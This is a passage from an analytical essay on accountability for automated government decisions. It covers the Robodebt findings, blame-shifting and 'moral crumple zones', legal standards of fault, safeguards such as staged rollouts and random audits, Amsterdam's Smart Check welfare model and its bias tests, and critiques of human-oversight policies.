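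In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the result and said it also supported his evidence that income averaging was a longstanding practice. The investigators had cited a government sample in which 714 of 1,117 income updates relied on "apportionment", a related method. In 457 of those 714, the file already held enough evidence for a proper calculation. This gives him some support, but the sample covers 2003 to 2020, which includes the Robodebt years, and a bad practice would not have been lawful just because it was longstanding.

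The public service's own inquiry applied a lower threshold for fault. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) examined 16 current and former officials. *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music* (Wong, 2024) reports that 12 of them had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times by failing to show care, integrity and diligence. Campbell and Leon accounted for 25 of the breaches, according to ACOSS, an Australian anti-poverty organisation. Both had left the public service, so the commissioner could not punish them. SBS's *News in Brief* (2024) reports that four people who still worked there received penalties such as fines and demotions.

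Campbell could breach the code and still be cleared of corruption because the inquiries applied different tests. The anti-corruption investigators considered whether she had misled cabinet on purpose. Like Rosen, they were looking for a moment of knowing wrongdoing and could not be sure there was one. The public service inquiry examined, as FitzPatrick would, whether she had taken the care her position required. Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy drew the same distinction in 2021. He said that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but that proving they knew the scheme was unlawful was "quite another thing".

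Wilson's case shows how one person's good faith can end. In 2015 she relied on a false assurance from another department. By 2017 she knew it was false, and she hid this from the Ombudsman. Withnell's deception helps excuse what she believed at the launch, but not what she did after the first warning.

### Many hands and crumple zones

Helen Nissenbaum had described many of the difficulties in finding someone to hold responsible two decades earlier, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She identified four barriers:

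- Many hands. So many people contribute to a system that nobody seems responsible for the result.
- Bugs. People treat software faults as inevitable, like bad weather, and so stop asking who should have prevented them.
- The computer as scapegoat. It is easy to blame a machine that made the decision, especially if nobody can see how.
- Ownership without liability. Companies claim the rights to their software while their contracts deny responsibility for the damage it does.

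Robodebt is a clear case of many hands. Campbell relied on Social Services for the law, Wilson relied on Human Services' promise not to average, and Morrison relied on both departments. Each had some reason to think that someone else had checked. Managers also spent much of early 2017 on faults in the online system while the legal question stayed open, which is close to Nissenbaum's point about bugs. The name "Robodebt" suggests that a robot was at fault, but a cabinet committee approved the scheme. The fourth barrier mattered less here because the government ran the scheme itself, but it can matter a lot when an agency buys its software.

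Each person involved in a scheme has the same duty to ask questions about it, however many others are involved. If five people could each have stopped it with one phone call, all five may be to blame for not making it, and sharing the blame doesn't reduce it for any of them.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crushes in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. After the Uber crash described earlier, prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

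Vasquez may well have deserved some blame, since prosecutors said she was streaming a television show at the time. But her employer had switched off the emergency brake and given one person the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove itself. Elish argues that investigators tend to stop once they have found an operator to blame, which can be true even when the operator is partly at fault.

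The formal findings on Robodebt mostly avoided shifting blame onto junior staff, because they extended to the heads of departments. It is less clear whether the departments avoided this internally. SBS reports that some senior officials deflected responsibility after giving junior staff unsustainable workloads. People outside an institution can also be blamed for its failures, as when the Post Office blamed subpostmasters for Horizon's false shortfalls.

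### Malice, carelessness or no fault at all

Courts have several ways to decide whether victims get money, and they differ in what a victim has to prove.

Misfeasance in public office is the most demanding test. Under English law, as the House of Lords restated it in *Three Rivers* (2000), a victim must show that an official acted in bad faith, either meaning to injure someone or knowing that they had no power to act and that their action would probably cause injury. Reckless indifference to both the lack of power and the probable injury also counts, but only if the official suspected the truth and went ahead regardless, so carelessness alone is not enough. The test suits someone who lies to a watchdog, but it would give most victims of good-faith harm no remedy.

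Negligence requires no bad motive. The victim must show that the agency owed them a duty of care, that it took too little care, and that this caused their loss. The duty is often hard to establish. In *Rowley v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2007), the English Court of Appeal decided that Britain's Child Support Agency owed parents no such duty, even if it handled their cases incompetently. Judges worry that officials who fear lawsuits will become defensive, and they note that parliament has already provided a right of appeal. But an appeal may restore a payment without compensating a family for losing its flat in the meantime.

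Some remedies don't depend on fault. The Australian government had to repay the money it had taken without a legal basis, regardless of what officials had known. The Dutch government offered affected parents €30,000 each, without asking them to prove who was to blame or exactly how much they had lost. Flat payments are quicker than individual assessments, but they give too little to the people who lost most. Many Dutch parents with larger claims have waited years for the rest of their compensation.

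In Robodebt, where compensation depended partly on fault, the government agreed to pay most of it only after the Royal Commission had used its legal powers to uncover what officials knew. Few victims of other systems can count on such an inquiry. Claimants can also lose benefits if the agency counts compensation as income. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government planned a law to exempt payments to about 125,000 people from tax and income tests.

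The standard of fault also affects whether officials admit mistakes. If victims must prove what an official knew, they could use a memo reading "I think this may be unlawful" against its writer, so a cautious official has a reason not to write it. The anti-corruption investigators faced a similar trade-off. They could force witnesses to answer, but prosecutors can't use key admissions made that way, so the investigators did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. The headline of Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* gives one victim's reaction.

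The best evidence that admitting mistakes need not be ruinous comes from medicine. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the care had been at fault. Many hospitals feared that this approach would bring a surge of lawsuits, but Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits at Michigan fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in the state, so the programme may not account for the whole drop.

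The most promising arrangement for victims of automated decisions separates compensation from blame. The agency would pay anyone who could show that a wrong decision caused them a loss, regardless of what officials knew. It should pay at least partly from its own budget, or it would have little reason to prevent further mistakes. Victims would still need an inquiry to find out what had happened.

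Personal penalties would then depend on how officials responded to warnings. An official who reported her own mistake at the first warning would face little penalty, even if she had been careless at the design stage. One who hid a warning or ignored several could lose her job. This rule would let some careless people off lightly, but it would give officials a reason to report problems early, when stopping the program would prevent most of the harm.

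## Which safeguards reduce these harms?

An official who reports a mistake early shortens the detection delay, one of the four factors in the harm formula. Other safeguards reduce the error rate, the number of decisions or the harm from each error. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards in controlled trials.

| Safeguard | What it reduces | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside validation | Error rate | Observational: outside tests exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model |
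| Human oversight | Error rate | Experimental but mixed: reviewers miss many errors, though warnings helped physicians in one trial |
| Staged rollout | Volume | Arithmetic and argument |
| Random audits | Detection delay | Observational: inspectors found faults in veterans' claims that nobody had complained about |
| Complaint monitoring | Detection delay | Observational: HMRC stopped opening enquiries within weeks of a surge in calls |
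| Stopping rules | Detection delay | Arithmetic and argument |
| Notice before payments stop | Harm per error | Argument |
| Fast reinstatement | Harm per error | Argument |

### Small steps and stopping rules

Suppose the agency had capped the payday program at 50 cases a week when it launched, and had taken eight weeks to find the fault. The fault could have affected at most 400 people (50 × 8), compared with 400,000 at the full 50,000 cases a week. If 2% of decisions were wrong, there would have been eight wrong decisions instead of 8,000. HMRC chose the same cap of 50 when it restarted its travel check.

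The cap helps only if the agency keeps it for longer than a fault takes to show. If the agency handled 50 cases in the first week and doubled the number every week, it would handle 12,750 cases in the same eight weeks. If a check gives people a month to reply, the agency should therefore keep each cap for well over a month before raising it.

A small first step can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, the chance of it appearing at least once in 400 cases is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%. At full volume, the same fault would harm 50 people a week. A further step of 5,000 cases would raise the chance of seeing it to over 99%, so an agency needs several steps of increasing size. The agency also has to keep the procedure the same throughout, or the results of one step will be of little use in predicting the next.

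The agency should decide before launch what result would make it stop the program, because a manager who has spent two years on a program can usually find a reason to give it another week. Suppose staff recheck all 50 cases each week and the agency is willing to tolerate 5% errors. It could commit to stopping if seven or more of the 50 turn out to be wrong. A program with a true error rate of 5% would trigger this rule in about one week in 85, while one with a rate of 20% would trigger it in about nine weeks out of ten.

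### Auditing the cases that nobody flagged

To find errors that don't lead to complaints, an agency can recheck a random sample of its decisions. The sample has to include cases that the system did not flag. Suppose a hospital uses a program to choose patients for follow-up visits from a nurse, and the program flags 500 of 10,000 patients. Rechecking only those 500 would not show how many of the other 9,500 should have been flagged.

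| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged and need a visit | 400 | 400 |
| Flagged but don't need one | 100 | 100 |
| Not flagged but need a visit | 20 | 600 |
| Share of patients in need whom the program finds | 95% | 40% |

An audit of flagged patients would reassure both hospitals equally, because 80% of the flags were right at each. Hospital B can find out about its 600 missed patients only by checking some of the 9,500 its program didn't flag. If it checked 190 of them at random, or one in 50, it would expect to find about 12 who needed a visit, which would suggest about 600 in all. With such a small sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 350 to 1,000, but even 350 would be alarming.

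Random checks also produce better data for training later models. A model trained only on cases somebody already found suspicious may do badly on everyone else, which was one of the problems with a welfare model in Amsterdam.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers already did this, but more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, so the city had good reason to want fewer needless ones. The city expected the model to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a report by journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

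The model scored each application using 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. The designers chose a type of model that people can interpret and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the code, points out that more than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

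The city tested the model for bias before using it on live applications. In May 2022 it ran the first version on about a year of earlier applications, and experts rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures of bias for this version, and they point in different directions:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
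| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be investigated needlessly, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that each group would bear the same burden. By that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

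The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Suppose the records include 100 people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 with a Western one, 40 of whom did. The designers give each of the 60 a weight of 0.83 and each of the other 40 non-Western people a weight of 1.25, so that both sets count as 50. In the Western group, the 40 who deserved investigation get 1.25 and the other 60 get 0.83. The weighted data then show no link between nationality and wrongdoing, so the model is less likely to learn one.

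After the reweighting, the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and the city hadn't tested for that. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew when measured as a share of flagged people. If groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation, no imperfect model can equalise all three measures in the table at once.

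The people the model would assess had opposed it early on. In autumn 2021 the team presented it to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city. In March 2022 the council called for the project to end. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate. It also objected to treating an applicant's year of birth as a sign of risk. The team removed age and some other variables but continued the project. The city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizens with a crucial role in the model's development, which flatters the city because the council had advised it to stop.

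Other reviewers, including the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, approved the project. City officials wrote in *Researchworthiness*, their public description of the model in the Algorithm Register, that the model chose applications better than staff did and treated almost all groups more equally. They also promised that an employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision. The description still contained these claims in September 2025, two years after the city stopped using the model.

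The live pilot ran for several months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The journalists found that the model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Its bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants.

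The city, by contrast, reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias test was inconclusive. It's hard to tell who is right about performance, partly because the journalists' accounts differ on whether caseworkers separately reviewed the same applications. If the model fully replaced the old process, as Lighthouse Reports says, nobody could compare the two directly. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the city set the threshold for flagging an application too low, which would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to fix.

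The reversed bias may be partly due to chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 72 of 800 men and 88 of 800 women. Women would then be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a gap at least this large would appear nearly one time in five even if the model treated both groups alike. The real counts may differ, but 1,600 applications is a small sample for measuring bias, so the city had some grounds for calling the result inconclusive.

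In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because he couldn't be sure that the model did not discriminate. The project manager had wanted to keep testing for about another year. The elected city council agreed to end the project the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Did the process work, or was the aim wrong?

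Amsterdam's careful process may count as a success. The city tested the model on old applications, compared it with caseworkers, tried it on a limited number of people and stopped when the results were poor. Robodebt's managers, by contrast, expanded the scheme without properly evaluating their pilot.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks the aim itself was mistaken. He doubts that judging citizens on data about past behaviour is legitimate, however carefully the city tests the model. He also warned that correcting a bias against migrants in general could leave a hard-to-detect bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain districts. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts points out that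 discrimination can really be established only after it has happened, and suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

The process did limit the harm, since the city stopped after a few months. But its tests could only show how well the model worked, and whether to profile applicants at all was a political question. The city had been working on the project for years before elected council members learned of it in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

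Stopping the model also didn't make the system fair. Applications went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. By 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. If Amsterdam was right to reject a model because it might discriminate, it should be at least as worried about a process it already knows is biased.

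### Human oversight as policy

Many governments rely on human reviewers, as Amsterdam planned to do. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found three approaches:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. An agency can get around such a rule by having someone click "approve".
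- Fourteen emphasise that officials can use their own discretion and override the algorithm.
- Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none of them defines the word precisely.

Green argues that policies that require human review of algorithms have two flaws. Most research suggests that people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors, so the promise of review makes a faulty system seem safer than it is. The policies also shift blame from the people who chose the system to those who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

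It is also odd to buy a system because it predicts better than the staff and then ask the same staff to catch its bad predictions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Loomis* (2016) has a similar problem. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but not to let the scores determine a sentence, and it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. As Green points out, a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

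Green proposes that agencies prove oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would have to do the following:

1. Justify using the algorithm at all. The more a decision depends on individual circumstances, the harder this should be.
2. Show that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. This would involve experiments with laypeople and then with the officials who would use it.
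3. Publish the evidence and get approval from the public or an elected body.
4. Monitor how officials use the algorithm after the launch, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar approval process for surveillance technology. City departments must publish reports on a proposed technology and get permission from the elected council before using it.

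Some evidence suggests that Green is too pessimistic about reviewers. Green acknowledges that workers in Allegheny County overrode many faulty risk scores, and the trial of warnings to physicians suggests that better design can help. Green also notes that people may use algorithms better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. This evidence supports testing oversight in each setting, as Green proposes, instead of assuming that it always fails.

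A more serious objection is that tests before launch may not predict how a system performs afterwards. Amsterdam's model looked fair on old applications but not on new ones. The proposal could also protect bad human decisions if agencies had to prove that a new system was better without testing their existing practice. An agency could reduce both problems by monitoring the system after launch and holding its officials to the same standard. But Green's proposal still rests on argument, because none of the policies Green examined required agencies to test how well people work with an algorithm before adopting it.

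### Notice and verification

Some legal safeguards control when a decision can take effect. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that the government must give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before ending their benefits. The court limited this requirement in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), when it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. Courts now weigh what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake, how far added safeguards would reduce that risk, and what those safeguards would cost the government.

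Under the US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, an agency generally can't cut someone's benefit because of a match between records until it has verified the information independently, notified the person and given them time to respond. Robodebt and HMRC's first rollout would both have broken such a rule. But the Act covers matches that involve federal records, so it may not apply when a state compares only its own files.

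Advance notice gives eligible people time to prove their entitlement before payments stop. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 eligible and 1,000 ineligible families, each receiving £100 a month. If it stops payments immediately, all 1,000 eligible families lose money. If it gives a month's notice and 70% of the eligible families prove their entitlement in time, only 300 lose money. The extra month costs the agency at most £100,000 in payments to ineligible families, and it may recover some of that money.

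For those 300 families, the harm depends on how quickly the agency restores their payments. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC could not provide average times for restoring payments after its first rollout, because its performance measures focused on compliance. An agency needs to record this delay to know whether it is getting shorter.

These rights are also weak if people can't enforce them. Reuben Steiger's opinion article in The Contrarian, *The Algorithm Said No*, argues that America's protections work only when someone sues, and that poor, sick and disabled people are least able to sue. He adds that Colorado weakened its rules on notice, explanation and human review in 2026, within weeks of the US Justice Department joining a lawsuit against them.

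### Rules for the systems themselves

Australia has been slow to change its law since Robodebt. The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The government responded in 2023 and began consulting on a framework in late 2024. Parliament has passed a narrower change, which takes effect on 10 December 2026. It will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make decisions that could significantly affect people. This disclosure would not have stopped Robodebt, whose victims needed to know how the department had calculated their debts.

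Public registers of algorithms can have the same weakness. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) worked with eight people from a Dutch city's government, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups. Using the city's public register, the group mapped a program that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. The participants helped identify hazards that the register alone did not reveal, such as people being unable to contest wrong decisions. Eight people are too few to show how well registers work in general, but the outdated claims in Amsterdam's entry are another reason not to rely on registers.

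Canada's directive on automated decisions requires federal departments to assess a system's likely impact before using it. In the version Green examined, a human had to make the final decision whenever the impact was "high" or "very high". This rule makes someone responsible for the decision, but that person may still miss a mistake.

The EU's AI Act classes many systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Reviewers of a high-risk system's decisions must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people,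 so it might never apply to the payday program.

A duty to give notice is much easier to enforce than a duty to review a decision properly. A court can check the date of a letter and the date payments stopped. To decide whether a reviewer could really have caught an error, the court would need the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce before launching a system.
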